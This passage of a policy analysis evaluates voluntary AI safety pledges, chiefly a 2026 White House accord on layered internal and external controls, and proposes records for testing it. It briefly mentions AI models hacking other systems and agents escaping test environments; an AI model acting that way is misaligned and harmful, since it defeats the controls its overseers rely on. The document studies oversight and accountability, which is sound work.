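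Meta, which did not sign the code, had published a safety framework, while Mistral, which did sign, still had none in June 2026. The code's safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, so the lack of a framework does not show that Mistral broke the code. Meta had also promised a framework in Seoul, so its framework does not show what companies do without a pledge.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives 18 models from signers an average transparency score of 27.6 and 21 models from non-signers an average of 26.3. The 18 models come from only four companies (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI), so they provide much less evidence than 18 independent cases would. Nearly all of the signers' lead comes from documents about how customers may use a model, which a company selling access to its models needs anyway. Signers were no more open about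 training data or computing costs.

The AI Act has not yet led most developers to explain how they comply. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined English-language documentation on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Of 1,394 model descriptions that mentioned the law, 1,128 mainly contained short statements about who was responsible for compliance, rather than how anyone complied. Developers can comply without mentioning the law, so these counts do not measure how many comply. They suggest that laws need precise disclosure requirements as much as pledges do.

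Companies have a stronger reason to follow the EU code than a pledge with no law behind it. But the legal backing also limits what a comparison with Meta can show. Meta didn't sign the code but has the same underlying legal duties as the signers, so any difference would reflect how companies chose to comply, not the effect of having a pledge instead of nothing.

### The White House accord of September 2026

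On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
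- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the auditors and the teams, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to several in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table compares the accord with the features above.

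| Feature | White House accord, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Precise promise | Four layers of control, with standards that the companies develop themselves |
| Baseline | None announced |
| Deadline | 31 December for an internal safety team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical controls; 31 January for minimum control standards; none for finishing an audit |
| Third-party verification | Yes, by an auditor that the company hires |
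| Published results | The roadmap, but no announced duty to publish audit findings |
| Penalty | None announced |
| Threat of law | The text allows for later legislation, but the president opposes it |

The accord has stronger verification than the 2023 commitments. Its requirement to fix problems also addresses, at least on paper, the weakness that the Belfer Center found. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that never gets access to its most important systems. The January deadline for the board committee is even weaker, because companies only "aim" to hold a meeting by then.

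A company could also keep many of these promises without changing its behavior. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. A high compliance score in February 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the accord had worked.

Supporters see the accord as a reasonable first step. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted it, called it "a start". Shri Narayanan, a professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

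Critics object to relying on the companies' goodwill. Robin Jia, also at the University of Southern California, pointed to the recent incidents in which AI models hacked other systems and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

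Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency polices broken public promises. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, on which Congress was at an impasse. The accord could reduce the pressure for a law, as in the experiments, but a new Congress takes office in January, led by Democrats, who have made AI safety a priority for debate. If the signers improve their controls in 2027, they may be responding to the prospect of a law rather than to the accord.

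The Dumfries House Principles are much less specific. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed them in Britain in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and protecting the environment. It is unclear whether they bind the signers. Principles this broad may influence later rules, but an assessor would have to invent most of the tests for whether a company had kept them.

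### What to record for a later test

Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious companies to compare with the accord's six signers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The comparison is imperfect because both companies signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft also signed the Dumfries House Principles. Nvidia, one of the signers, is hard to compare with them because it mainly makes chips. There are only 28 ways to label two of the eight companies as non-signers, so a permutation test could meet the 5% threshold only if the two actual non-signers had the two worst results.

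Coglianese urges governments to design voluntary programmes with evaluation in mind, so that they can show what the programmes achieve. For the accord, that would mean recording the following for all eight companies:

- **Practices before signing.** Researchers need to know which companies already had an internal safety team, an outside evaluator and a board committee on 28 September 2026. They also need the position before July, because the Hugging Face break-in may have led companies to tighten their controls before the accord existed.
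- **Policies as they stood.** Dated copies of safety frameworks and auditors' terms would show whether a company kept a promise or rewrote it.
- **The audits.** Useful details include who chose and paid the auditor, which systems it could examine, when it finished, how many serious problems it found and how many the company fixed. Non-signers should report any similar audits.
- **Incidents and exposure.** The records should cover every escape from a test environment, the kind of test, the hours that agents ran and who discovered the problem.
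- **Other pressures.** A list of the laws, investigations and other pledges that applied to each company at each date would help separate their effects from the accord's.
- **Reasons for signing or refusing.** Interviews soon after the decision would show whether a company had already planned the changes. Executives may remember their reasons differently once they know how the accord turned out.
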